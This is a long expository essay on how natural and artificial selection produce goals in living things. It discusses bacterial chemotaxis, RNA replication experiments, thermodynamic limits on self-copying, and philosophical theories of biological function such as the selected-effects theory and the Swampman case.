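# How evolution gives rise to goals, and whether artificial selection can do the same

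## What selection is and what counts as a goal

Organisms behave as if they want things, although the physics and chemistry they run on involve no wanting. Since Darwin, the usual explanation has been natural selection, in which inherited differences spread because the organisms that carry them leave more descendants. One version of this explanation traces every goal in the living world back to molecules that copied themselves and competed for raw material. Whether that version is right depends on what selection can do, and at least as much on what we count as a goal, which is hard to decide even for a bacterium.

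*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims towards sugar without steering. It alternates straight runs of about one second with tumbles of about a tenth of a second (*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*). Each tumble leaves it pointing in a random new direction, according to the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*. As it swims, the cell compares the sugar concentration around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and it tumbles less if the concentration has risen. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards the source. Its memory of the earlier concentration consists of methyl groups, small chemical tags that one enzyme attaches to the cell's receptors and another removes. The cells can detect sugar at low concentrations. *Chemotaxis Toward Sugars in Escherichia coli*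 (Adler, Hazelbauer and Dahl, 1973) lists glucose among the sugars that attract them at concentrations near or below 10⁻⁵ molar, or about 2 milligrams of glucose per litre.

Experiments that Julius Adler published in 1969 make it awkward to say that the bacterium wants food. As *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* recounts them, the cells swam towards some chemicals that they cannot metabolise and failed to swim towards others that they metabolise extensively. Some mutants could still digest certain attractants but no longer swam towards them. The results are commonly taken to show that the cell responds to whatever excites its receptors, regardless of its value as food, though the same paper calls the evidence only "seemingly compelling". An observer could say that the cell's goal is food, sugar, or a certain state of its receptors, or that it has a mechanism but no goal, and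 watching it swim would not show which description is right.

### How selection works

Biologists have often tried to boil natural selection down to a few conditions. The list that people cite most comes from Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in body or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: the different forms survive and reproduce at different rates.
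3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents.

The third condition here is the looser version that later writers prefer. Lewontin originally required fitness itself to be heritable, which *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) shows is too strict. Suppose that height is heritable and that tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation. The next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on the number of offspring from then on.

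These conditions do not require genes, and Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would do just as well. They also do not require anyone to choose or look ahead. More surprisingly, they do not require scarcity, even though Darwin came to the idea through Malthus's essay on overpopulation. Two strains of bacteria in a flask with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one strain divides sooner than the other. Anyone who derives goals from competition for resources is therefore adding the premise that resources are scarce to the theory of selection. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) note in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* that every real population runs into limits as it gets denser, so this premise is usually safe.

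A replicator is anything that gets copied, whether by itself or by something else, with occasional errors that later copies inherit. Genes are the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a gene that makes deer faster. The gene is the replicator, and the deer is its "vehicle", Richard Dawkins's term for the organism in which the gene has its effects. Selection does not strictly need replicators, though. A child is not a copy of its mother, but Godfrey-Smith argues that it is enough for offspring to be more like their parents than like individuals picked at random from the parents' generation.

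Fitness, in its simplest sense, is the number of offspring that an individual leaves, or more exactly the number of surviving offspring it can expect to leave. (Biologists use other definitions too, and these can disagree.) Modest differences in fitness add up quickly. Take equal numbers of two variants, A and B, that reproduce without sex and then die, and let every A leave three offspring and every B four. To find B's share of the next generation, multiply its present share by its fitness and divide by the average fitness of the population:

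new share of B = old share of B × 4 ÷ average fitness

The average starts at 3.5, so B's share goes from 50% to 57% in the first generation. The average then rises a little because more of the population is B, and B's share reaches 64%, 70%, 76%, 81%, 85% and 88% over the next six generations. The share after seven generations is 4⁷ ÷ (3⁷ + 4⁷), or 16,384 ÷ 18,571.

A need not have been harmed in the meantime. If there were 100 of each variant at the start and unlimited room, there are now 218,700 A's. If there is room for only 200 individuals, and both variants are equally likely to die, each variant's share is the same as with unlimited room. But A has shrunk from 100 to about 24, and an onlooker might well say that B was winning a struggle.

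The figures are averages, and a new variant that starts from a single individual can easily die out by bad luck. J. B. S. Haldane worked out the odds, and Smith and colleagues go through his derivation. If members of a stable population each leave an average of one surviving offspring, and a new mutant and its descendants each leave an average of 1 + *s*, the mutant has a probability of only about 2*s* of founding a lasting lineage when *s* is small. So about 98 of every 100 mutants with a 1% advantage disappear. Selection "favours" all 100 only in the sense that their odds are better than those of a mutant without the advantage.

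In artificial selection, people set the criterion. Suppose the 3 and the 4 come from a grower who saves three seeds from every tall wheat plant and four from every short one. Wheat mostly pollinates itself, so the arithmetic hardly changes. Godfrey-Smith thinks biology has no theoretical need to distinguish natural from artificial selection, because preference and choice also play a causal part in many cases of "natural" selection, with or without humans. The distinction is still useful for studying goals, because the grower can state the criterion in advance and can change it. So can the programmer of an evolutionary algorithm, a program that copies and varies candidate solutions to a problem. The programmer writes the criterion as a fitness function, an explicit score that determines which candidates the program copies.

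When a grower selects wheat for shortness, the grower chooses that criterion, and the wheat itself does not want to be short. Lewontin's conditions do not imply that a population under selection will come to contain anything that wants something.

### Three things that people call goals

Much of the disagreement about whether bacteria or genes have goals comes from using the word "goal" for three different things. An as-if goal is an end state that a thing's behaviour or structure tends to bring about, whether or not anything in it represents that state. A function is what a part or trait is for, which the part or trait can fail to do. A represented goal is an end state that the entity itself represents and uses to choose its actions. Here is how five cases fit these definitions.

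| | As-if goal | Function | Represented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | Reaching the sea | None | None |
| Thermostat | A room at 20 °C | Controlling the heating | Arguable |
| Heart | Blood in circulation | Pumping | None |
| Bacterium | Being where there is more sugar | Its receptors and its swimming have functions | Unsettled |
| Person planning a trip to Lisbon | Arriving in Lisbon | Memory and foresight have functions | Arriving in Lisbon |

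The river shows how easily something can have an as-if goal. If someone dams it, the water rises until it flows over or around the dam, which looks much like persistence. Gravity fully explains this, and talk of a goal adds nothing to the explanation. A river also doesn't malfunction when it dries up in a desert, whereas a heart does when it quivers without moving any blood. Philosophers disagree about where the standard for a working heart comes from. Some look to the heart's evolutionary past, others to what it contributes to the living body now. The thermostat's standard is easier to explain, because it comes from the people who made it.

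The thermostat comes close to meeting the definition of representing a goal. Its dial setting stands for a temperature, and the device switches the heating on or off by comparing that setting with the temperature of the room. Someone who thinks representation requires more, such as the ability to use the same representation in different plans, will say the thermostat doesn't represent a goal. But it seems to come closer than the bacterium does. Although *E. coli* keeps a record of how much sugar there was a few seconds ago, nothing in the mechanism as described stores a target amount of sugar.

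Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, report that biologists and philosophers disagree about whether a bacterium represents anything. Some hold that only organisms with a nervous system can do so, and others find that too strict. Bourrat and Barron avoid this question by using a different test for whether something is even a candidate for having goals. The test is whether the thing can keep itself going and reproduce after being moved from its place to somewhere else in its normal environment. A free-living bacterium passes, but a heart fails unless a surgeon reconnects it, so although it makes sense to say that the heart is for pumping blood, it makes very little sense to say that it has a goal. A human gene also fails, because it needs its place on a chromosome and the cell's machinery to be copied. Autonomous retrotransposons,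 which are stretches of DNA that encode the enzymes for their own copying, pass the test inside a cell.

Bourrat and Barron acknowledge a weakness in the test, which is that someone has to decide what a thing's normal environment is, and that decision is partly arbitrary. Passing the test also makes the bacterium only a candidate for having a goal. They add that any goal one ascribes is relative to a stretch of time. For example, a cheetah's goal is to catch prey if one watches it for an afternoon, but to produce offspring if one watches it for some years.

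The traveller is the only clear case of a represented goal in the table. She has in mind a state of affairs that does not exist yet, and it shapes what she does today. She books a flight, and when the airline cancels it, she looks up trains. She can also have one kind of goal without the other two. If she plans the trip in detail year after year but never goes, she has a represented goal that her behaviour does not tend to bring about. Going to Lisbon need not have any biological function either.

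Biologists call the more modest sort of purposiveness "teleonomic", a word Colin Pittendrigh coined in 1958 to replace "teleological" (Dresow and Love 2023, *Teleonomy*). The older word had come to suggest that purposes bring about their own means, as if fish had acquired swim bladders because they needed to control their buoyancy. Pittendrigh wanted biologists to be able to describe living things as directed towards ends without implying that anything had foreseen those ends. Ernst Mayr took up the term in 1961 and tied it to behaviour that runs on a genetic programme, such as a bird's migration. Evolution itself is not teleonomic in either Pittendrigh's or Mayr's sense. Dresow and Love doubt that biologists still need the word, since it is roughly a synonym for "goal-directedness" and there is no agreement on what that covers.

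Describing a trait by its purpose is a useful shorthand. Bourrat and Barron remark that a full mechanical account of the heart would fill a book, and that "it is for pumping blood" is often all anyone needs. But the shorthand can also mislead. Biologists once thought the role of worker bees was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which obscured a more complicated arrangement in which the workers collectively control her.

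### What history could fix

The subject divides into three questions. The first is whether a thing's physical and evolutionary history fixes its goals. The second is whether people can create goals in something by choosing the criterion for what reproduces, as breeders do and, on some accounts of training, AI developers do. The third is whether anyone can find out the selection target, the trait or outcome that selection favoured, as opposed to traits that merely came along with it.

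*E. coli* illustrates why the last of these is hard. Where its ancestors lived, exciting the receptors, finding sugar and finding food presumably went together most of the time, so a cell that swam towards one swam towards all three. To learn what living cells respond to, Adler needed chemicals for which the three did not go together. His results alone do not show which of them mattered to the ancestors' survival.

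The question of whether history fixes goals is ambiguous, because "fix" can mean cause, limit or fully determine. The weakest claim is that history causes goals, meaning that a creature pursues what it does because of what happened to its ancestors, and a different past would have led to different goals. For evolved creatures this is hardly in doubt. A stronger claim is that history limits goals by making some of them impossible. *E. coli* cannot swim towards a chemical that has no effect on its sensors, however nourishing the chemical may be. The strongest claim is that history fully determines goals, so that two things with the same history could not differ in what they pursue, and this does not follow from the claim that history causes goals.

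The three claims are fairly similar when applied to bacteria, because cells with the same genes in the same conditions mostly swim towards the same things. They differ more when applied to people. Identical twins share all their ancestors and almost all their DNA, yet one may plan a trip to Lisbon while the other plans a trip to Oslo. Their evolutionary history explains much of why both are curious, mobile and able to plan, and it probably rules out some ambitions, but it does not determine which city each chooses. If we count every event in each twin's life as part of her history, and physics is deterministic, then the whole of the past does determine the choice of Lisbon. But it determines the course of every river in the same way, so selection has no special part in that explanation.

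## From self-copying molecules to organisms that pursue things

Even the weakest claim, that history causes goals, needs a history that could have done it. The usual one begins with chemistry and has about seven steps:

1. A flow of energy keeps a chemical system going.
2. A molecule in the system serves as a template for copies of itself, and some copies contain errors.
3. Building blocks run short, so it matters how fast each variant multiplies.
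4. The variants that multiply fastest become common.
5. Their distant descendants have control loops, which adjust an organism's behaviour to its circumstances.
6. Inner signals such as taste and pain stand in for survival and death.
7. Some animals represent a state of affairs that does not exist yet, and act to bring it about.

Most of these steps are fairly uncontroversial individually. But the last step requires a represented goal, which is very different from anything in the first, so it matters at which step each sense of "goal" begins to apply.

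Some systems behaved as if they had goals before anything could copy itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes organisms as dissipative structures, systems that keep their organisation only while energy and materials flow through them. Flames and hurricanes are also dissipative structures. A candle flame bends in a draught and then straightens, so an onlooker could say its goal is to stand upright.

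Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that an observer can ascribe a goal to any process in which many starting states lead to a few final ones. Her example is a gas in two connected chambers, with an imaginary demon at the door who lets molecules pass to the left but never to the right. Wherever the molecules start, they all end up on the left, and someone who watches only the gas could say that it has the goal of shrinking. If the observer counts the demon and its memory as part of the system, the apparent goal disappears, because the memory still records where each molecule began. By this standard as-if goals are easy to find, and finding one in a molecule that copies itself is unremarkable. Heylighen applies a stricter standard when he denies that rivers have goals, pointing out that a river that runs dry does nothing to replenish itself.

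### Competition among bare molecules

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) copied the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in test tubes. RNA is a chain molecule related to DNA, and it carries this virus's genes. An enzyme called replicase copies the chain, but only if it recognises the RNA as the right kind.

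The experimenters mixed purified replicase with RNA building blocks, added a trace of viral RNA and kept the tube at 35 °C for 20 minutes. They then moved 0.02 of the 0.25 millilitres to a fresh tube that contained enzyme and building blocks but no RNA. They made 74 transfers in this way. Each transfer carried over only 8% of the liquid, so a variant had to multiply more than twelvefold in every tube to keep up its numbers. From the fourteenth transfer on, they shortened the incubation in stages, ending at 5 minutes, to favour the molecules that the enzyme finished copying first.

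Qβ RNA has to carry the instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the replicase when it is inside a bacterium, but it didn't need them in the tubes. After the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus, by the ninth the product contained no full-length RNA, and by the 74th the molecule had lost 83% of its length. The final variant produced new molecules 15 times as fast as the original, partly because the same amount of material makes about six times as many chains at 17% of the length. Material also went into new chains 2.6 times as fast, which suggested to Mills and colleagues that the variant also worked better with the replicase.

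Random fragments of the viral RNA were shorter but could not complete the copying process. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. The review also describes a repeat of the experiment with a little ethidium bromide, a dye that hinders copying. After 25 transfers the RNA had three small mutations and was more resistant to the dye.

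The population of RNA molecules behaved as if it had a goal, fast copying, but no individual molecule did. Each molecule kept the sequence it started with, and the mixture changed because some sequences left more copies than others. The recognition sequence has a better claim to a function than anything earlier. It persisted because only molecules with it were copied, and a damaged recognition sequence fails to do what the intact ones did. If a part's function is the effect for which selection kept it, then functions began here, long before organisms.

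The experiment has some obvious limits as a model of early life. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA did not replicate itself, since an enzyme supplied from outside did the copying, though it still counts as a replicator in the broad sense. The experimenters also chose the timetable. They did not pick out individual molecules, but they set the criterion of speed and tightened it as they went along, which makes this artificial selection. In the argument's third step building blocks run short, whereas here every transfer brought fresh supplies, so time was probably the scarcest resource in the tubes.

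Competition among molecules does not always reduce them to a single short, fast-copying kind, as it did when researchers supplied the enzyme. In later experiments, researchers put the gene for Qβ replicase on the RNA itself and added the machinery that bacteria use to make proteins, so the RNA had to supply its own enzyme. Short RNAs that lacked the gene soon appeared and relied on the enzyme that longer RNAs supplied. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* calls them parasites. The longer RNAs could still persist when the mixture was divided among tiny droplets of water in oil. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* reports that a single kind of RNA eventually gave rise to a network of several kinds.

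### What copying costs in heat

The physicist Jeremy England derived a minimum for the heat that a self-copying system must release (England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*). He started from the fact that the laws governing colliding molecules work equally well backwards. A new bacterium could turn back into the food it came from under these laws, but this is extremely improbable. The more probable a process is compared with its reversal, the more entropy (roughly, microscopic disorder) it has to produce.

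For copying, England compared two rates. Over a short time, the chance that a replicator makes a copy is proportional to *g*, its rate of copying. The chance that the new copy reverts to the exact ingredients it came from is proportional to δ, its rate of decay. The bound is then

*q* ÷ *kT* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g* ÷ δ)

where *q* is the heat released in making one copy, *T* is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy), and Δ*s* is the change in the entropy of the materials themselves, in units of *k*. The left side is the total entropy produced.

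England's simplest case is an RNA molecule that joins two smaller pieces into a copy of itself and doubles in number in about an hour. Water breaks the bond between the pieces with a half-life of about four years, or 35,000 hours, and the natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5. England takes Δ*s* to be negligible, so the copying must release heat of at least 10.5 times *kT*. At room temperature *kT* is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole, which makes the minimum about 6.3 kilocalories per mole (England gives 7). The actual reaction releases around 10. If the molecule were DNA, whose bonds last about 30 million years, the minimum would be 16, which is more than the reaction can supply, so a DNA copier of this type could not double in an hour.

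Because the formula limits the ratio of copying to decay, a fragile molecule can multiply faster than a durable one for the same release of heat. This counts against the idea that molecules strive to last. If the available energy allows a ratio of 1,000, a molecule that lasts 1,000 hours on average can make at most one copy an hour, while one that lasts 100 hours can make at most ten.

The link between heat and irreversibility is sound. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived it by a different route and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. But Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that England's application of it to replicators fails. Every chemical reaction has a reverse. The reverse of copying is "uncopying", in which one molecule helps another of its kind break down into its ingredients. The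 reverse of unaided decay is unaided formation, in which a molecule forms without a template. Thermodynamics requires copying to be favoured over uncopying by exactly as much as unaided formation is favoured over unaided decay. So if the molecules mostly decay unaided, they must also mostly form unaided, which means they are not replicators.

Real replicators usually decay into waste rather than back into their original ingredients. England knew this and used the rate of decay into waste as a stand-in for the rate of reversion, assuming that reversion would be slower still. Kolchinsky replies that it need not be. RNA copying releases a small by-product, pyrophosphate, and where pyrophosphate is plentiful the reverse reaction has run as fast as a minute per link, against about four years for breakage by water. For *E. coli* the inequality holds but constrains very little. Using the rate at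 which the bacteria actually die, the lower bound is 7.6 *kT* per division, which is less than the energy from a single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, and tens of billions of times below the real figure.

Even a correct bound would not explain the ends that organisms pursue. The formula contains a copying rate, a decay rate, heat and entropy, and two bacteria could have the same values for all four while swimming towards different chemicals. In the preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) acknowledges the more basic problem that a description of atoms does not include the "self" in self-replication. Somebody has to decide which arrangements of atoms count as a bacterium before anyone can say that a flask contains two. England imagines asking a microbiologist to go through every possible arrangement and count the bacteria, but other people could sort the same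 arrangements in any number of other ways.

### From a control loop to a bad taste

Selection among bare RNA molecules changes only what later molecules are like, whereas a control loop changes what an organism does during its own life. One of the simplest such loops is chemotaxis, the swimming of bacteria towards or away from chemicals. In *E. coli*, an enzyme attached to the receptors passes phosphate groups to a messenger protein, which drifts to the motors that turn the cell's flagella and makes them reverse, causing the cell to tumble. When the receptors detect more of an attractant, such as a sugar, the enzyme slows down and the cell tumbles less. Within seconds to minutes, changes in the methyl groups that serve as the cell's memory restore the enzyme's activity. Tumbling then returns to roughly its usual rate, even though the attractant is still there, and only a further rise will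 suppress it again.

If the loop were wired the other way, so that a rise in sugar made the cell tumble more, the cell would drift away from sugar. Such a cell would be physically possible and no more complicated than a normal one, but it would leave fewer descendants where sugar was food and food was scarce. On this account, selection determines the direction of the loop. The as-if goal then belongs to the individual cell, since each bacterium corrects its own course. The loop also has a function, if anything does, and it can fail to perform it.

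Heylighen calls mechanisms like this "vicarious selectors", a term from Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology. A vicarious selector works inside the organism, rejecting a wrong action before natural selection can eliminate the organism for it. Heylighen's example is an animal that bites into a bitter berry and spits it out. Rivals of its ancestors sometimes died from swallowing such berries, and now the bitter taste makes the animal reject them before they can poison it.

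Such a signal can be wrong most of the time and still help an animal survive. Suppose that one bitter berry in twenty is deadly and the rest are harmless food. An animal that eats ten of them has about a 60% chance of surviving. An animal that spits out all ten survives, though it usually wastes nine or ten harmless berries. Unless the animal is starving, spitting out bitter berries is much safer than eating them. But this crude rule responds only to bitterness, so it wouldn't protect the animal from a tasteless poison.

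According to Heylighen, evolution stacks such selectors in a hierarchy. The oldest is the cell membrane, which lets some molecules in and keeps others out. Pain comes much later and makes an animal pull back before an injury gets worse. Anticipation comes later still and lets an animal that sees a thorn bush walk round it before getting hurt. Each layer reacts earlier than the one below and corrects some of its mistakes. For example, an animal that goes by taste alone will eat a sweet but poisonous fruit, but one that also remembers being ill may avoid it.

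This is a persuasive account of why organisms respond to proxies. Heylighen goes further, saying that an organism's instinctive values are its "internal representation" of the demands of fitness. But if bitterness represents anything, it is more plausibly something in the berry than the number of the animal's surviving offspring. He also holds that in living things an internal drive has replaced the external force that keeps a flame or a river going. He bases this drive on autopoiesis, a living system's continual production of its own parts. In a bacterium, it is hard to see what the drive would be beyond the receptors, the membrane and the other loops. He may mean only that these work together to keep the cell alive, in which case "drive" is a convenient name for an as-if goal.

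Taste and pain are borderline cases for the last sense of "goal". A thirsty animal has an inner state that registers a lack of water, and it stops drinking when that state goes away. This is roughly as good a case as the thermostat's dial, but it is less clear that the animal has in mind a state of affairs to reach. This is clearer with the thorn bush, because the animal avoids a pain it does not feel yet. Heylighen credits all living things with goals, but he separates organisms that respond only to conditions they sense from those that can also respond to conditions they conceive. *E. coli* reacts to the sugar that is there. An animal with a more advanced nervous system can compare several possible futures and pick one to aim for. He thinks humans can do this consciously and that other mammals probably can too. This is a reasonable guess, but his paper offers no experiments to settle where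 the ability begins.

Represented goals in the full sense therefore appear only at the seventh step. A bacterium can swim only towards what excites its receptors, but an animal that can represent arbitrary places and events can aim at something none of its ancestors encountered. This ability to imagine presumably evolved because it helped animals find water and mates and avoid predators, but nothing restricts it to those subjects.

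### What selection has to start with

The argument so far explains goals mainly by selection. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that selection cannot be the whole explanation. They start from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a numerical reward, and ask where rewards come from. An engineer supplies the program's rewards, while one theory derives an animal's rewards from homeostasis, the regulation of things like temperature and blood sugar around set points. On this theory, food is rewarding when it brings a depleted body back towards its set point, and the set points are supposed to come from evolution. But natural selection needs something that already holds together and makes copies of itself, so it cannot explain the origin of the first such thing.

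Autogenesis, a model developed by Deacon and others, has been proposed to fill this gap. It combines two chemical processes, each of which would use up its materials and stop if it ran alone. In one, molecules speed up each other's production. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a closed shell. If the first process produces the material for the shell, a shell tends to form where production is fastest. It then encloses the productive molecules and stops them from using up their supplies, whereas a candle flame keeps consuming the wax it depends on until it goes out. If something breaks the shell, the contents spill out, production starts again, and one or more new shells form, so the same process accomplishes both repair and reproduction.

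Hamidi and Deacon consider a unit like this the first thing that can itself succeed or fail. They distinguish two levels of goal in its descendants. The terminal goal is persistence, by which they mean surviving long enough to replicate. Instrumental goals serve the terminal goal, and in a bacterium they include chemotaxis and keeping acidity, temperature and water balance within bounds.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that instrumental goals of this kind are limits to stay within and do not reduce to a single score. Suppose an animal gathers ten units of food on a day in the open, at a 2% risk of being eaten, and none on a day in hiding, at no risk. If it can tolerate an average risk of 1% a day, it cannot go out every day, but it can go out every other day and average five units. If each kind of day had a fixed score, going out half the time would always score exactly midway between always going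 out and always hiding, so it could never score higher than both. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that no reward of the standard kind captures such a goal.

The Qβ experiment shows that selection doesn't require a self-maintaining unit, since the RNA evolved for 74 transfers without maintaining anything. But it could do so only because a virus had evolved the enzyme that copied it and three people kept refilling the tubes, and the origin of life had neither the enzyme nor the people. Hamidi and Deacon therefore have good reason to say that something had to keep copying going before selection could improve it. It is much less certain that this was an autogen. Their paper describes a theoretical model, and a simple copying molecule in a setting that happened to keep supplying its ingredients remains a possible alternative. They regard such a lucky start as close to a miracle, and they may be right,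 but nobody knows the odds.

The word "goal" in "terminal goal" is also questionable. Van Hateren (2013), in *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, argues that ordinary Darwinian evolution produces only as-if goals, and that treating survival as a real goal of organisms tacitly assumes that existing is better than not existing. On this view, physical systems have no value to themselves. Persistence in Hamidi and Deacon's sense is certainly an as-if goal of a bacterium, and many of the bacterium's parts have the function of contributing to it. But the bacterium does not represent its own persistence, so it does not have that goal in the sense that the traveller has the goal of reaching Lisbon.

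Van Hateren proposes that real goals begin when organisms estimate their own fitness and act on the estimate. Many cells mutate more when they are short of food or exposed to toxins. In van Hateren's simulations, lineages that mutated more when their estimated fitness was low drove lineages with a constant mutation rate to extinction. Most mutations do harm, but a lineage that is already doing badly has less to lose. The simulations show that such an arrangement can evolve, but they are weaker support for calling it a genuine goal. A stressed cell contains something that rises and falls with its prospects, much as *E. coli* contains a record of recent sugar, but neither cell represents a state that it is trying to reach.

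### How much physics fixes

Physical law limits what can evolve, but it does not fix the goals of living things. Nothing can keep copying itself without a supply of energy or without producing entropy, and no cell can steer by a chemical that has no effect on it. England's bound would have added a tighter limit of the same sort if it had worked for growth and decay rates.

But these limits still allow many different outcomes. Spiegelman's group used the same RNA, enzyme and chemistry and got one outcome in plain solution and another with a trace of dye. A bacterium that avoids sugar is as consistent with physical law as one that seeks it, and the one that avoids it would do better in a pool where sugar always came with a poison. Luck also affects which improvements a lineage gets, since most mutants with a small advantage die out before they can spread.

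The genetic code is a well-known example of the same mixture. Cells translate genes into proteins by reading them in groups of three letters, each standing for a particular amino acid. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* describes the chemist Manfred Eigen's model of early evolution, in which logical necessity and chemical law had to combine with coincidence. It holds that the matching of letter groups to amino acids developed randomly. That may be too strong, because similar groups tend to stand for chemically similar amino acids, which reduces the effect of copying errors and suggests that selection helped shape the matching. Still, chemistry does not seem to have determined the specific code that nearly all organisms share.

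The dye, the poison and the lucky mutant are physical too, but no physical law alone required them to appear. Particular events like these will explain most of why one animal wants what another ignores. Cats, for instance, cannot taste sweetness because one of the two genes for the mammalian sweet receptor no longer works in them. They are largely indifferent to sugar, although their cells burn glucose much as ours do. The gene may have broken after their ancestors turned to eating meat, when it no longer mattered, or it may have broken first and helped turn them towards meat.

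## Whether having a goal depends on history or on present organisation

Calling the cat's sweetness gene broken judges it against a standard. A stone cannot taste sugar either, but nobody calls it broken. The obvious difference is that the gene once helped to build a working receptor in the cat's ancestors. If such standards always come from the past, then what a part is for, and perhaps what a whole animal wants, depends on facts that nobody could discover by examining the animal today. The alternative is that purposes depend on how a thing is organised now, whatever its origin.

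### Why a heart can fail

The selected-effects theory, the best-known historical answer, holds that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Philosophers of biology usually credit the theory to Karen Neander (1983) and Ruth Millikan (1984), who developed it independently. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that Goblot, a forgotten French philosopher, had an early form of it by 1900. Goblot noticed that blood cells take up carbon monoxide as well as oxygen, but that physiologists call only the uptake of oxygen a function. He concluded that a function must help explain why the cells exist.

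For the heart, the reasoning goes like this:

1. In the past, hearts varied in how well they pumped blood, and offspring inherited the differences.
2. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring because their hearts pumped well.
3. Today's animals therefore have hearts partly because earlier hearts pumped blood.
4. A part's function is whichever of its effects explains, in this way, why parts of its kind exist.
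5. So the function of a heart is to pump blood.

Most of this is ordinary biology. Step 4 is the philosophical claim, and it excludes the heart's thumping noise because the noise did not help any ancestor leave offspring.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, lists what a theory of function ought to achieve. It should separate functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose holding up glasses. It should make sense of explanations of a trait by its effects, as when biologists propose that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. It should also allow a part to have a function that it cannot perform.

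The selected-effects theory explains malfunction especially well. A heart in fibrillation quivers instead of pumping, but pumping is still its function because it descends from hearts that spread because they pumped. If functions were simply present effects, quivering would be one of this heart's functions and pumping would not. Healthy parts can also fail to perform their function. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, borrows Millikan's example of sperm, which exist because sperm fertilise eggs, although most sperm never do. Functions set a non-moral standard, which Millikan compares to an average, from which a thing can depart without doing anything wrong.

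This theory of functions does not by itself explain goals. Millikan connects functions to minds through representation, arguing that what an inner state represents depends on the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use it. If we extend this to desires, thirst is a desire for water because states like it made ancestral animals drink, and drinking kept them alive. Representing a goal would then require a history, because functions depend on one. Someone could accept that a heart's function depends on its history but reject this extension to desires.

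The selected-effects theory has trouble with some ordinary biological cases. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, describe a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest another kind of sugar. The mutation helps the cell immediately, but on this theory it has no function until selection has acted on it. Defenders can call it a lucky accident until then, which seems tolerable. Ostrich wings are a harder case, since they exist partly because the birds' remote ancestors flew, yet they are not for flying. Godfrey-Smith proposed counting only recent selection, but that requires deciding how recent. Capraru thinks that no historical theory has yet explained how a trait can lose a function that helped to bring it into existence.

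### Selection within a lifetime

Like natural selection, trial-and-error learning keeps some variants and discards others. A rat in a cage might run, jump or pull a lever. If pulling the lever brings food, the rat will pull it more often and do the other things less. We can then say that the rat pulls the lever because that brings food, which explains the behaviour by its effect, just as we explained the heart. Several selected-effects theorists, including Millikan, accept that trial and error creates new functions in this way.

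Garson goes further and includes things that last without making copies of themselves. In a newborn mouse, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, but within a few weeks only one remains connected. The surviving connection has outlasted its competitors because of something it did, and on Garson's generalised theory that is enough to give it a function. Similar competition among connections in the brain helps build the visual cortex, and it may help a region that has lost its usual input take over work for another sense.

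Garson argues that the original theory has no good reason to insist on copying. The theory was attractive because it separated functions from accidents, explained why a trait is there, and allowed for malfunction. A surviving nerve connection meets these requirements as well as an inherited heart does. Critics worry that the generalised theory makes functions too common. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, for example, but their hardness is surely not for anything. Garson replies that the members of a population must affect one another's survival. Nerve connections on the same muscle fibre compete, and one survives at the others' expense, but a pebble usually lasts just as long whatever happens to its neighbours. This answers the pebble objection fairly well, though there must be borderline cases, such as crystals growing in the same pool.

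With this change, the relevant history no longer has to be evolutionary. If one identical twin learns to calm down by playing the piano and the other by running, their habits have different functions. The theory originally tied purposes to ancestry, but it now allows new ones to appear within days.

### A person with no past

Donald Davidson supplied the standard test case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree turns into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and greets Davidson's friends, whom he has never met. Davidson doubted that Swampman had any thoughts, because Swampman had never learned anything. Swampman also has no ancestors, which is a further problem on the selected-effects theory.

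Suppose his body is short of water. His mouth is dry, he goes to the kitchen, and when the tap there doesn't work he tries the one in the bathroom. He clearly has the as-if goal of drinking. But the fact that earlier hearts pumped blood doesn't explain why his heart exists, so on the selected-effects theory it isn't for pumping. If desires depend on functions, he doesn't want water either.

Capraru accepts that Swampman's traits have no functions, and refers readers to Neander for why this is less strange than it sounds. One way to see this is to imagine a lion, formed by chance, with two short stubs on its back. On an ordinary animal, such stubs might be useless remnants of wings, wings that had failed to develop, or harmless lumps, and the animal's ancestry would settle which. The lion formed by chance has no ancestors, so nothing could settle what its stubs are, even if we knew the position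 of every molecule in its body.

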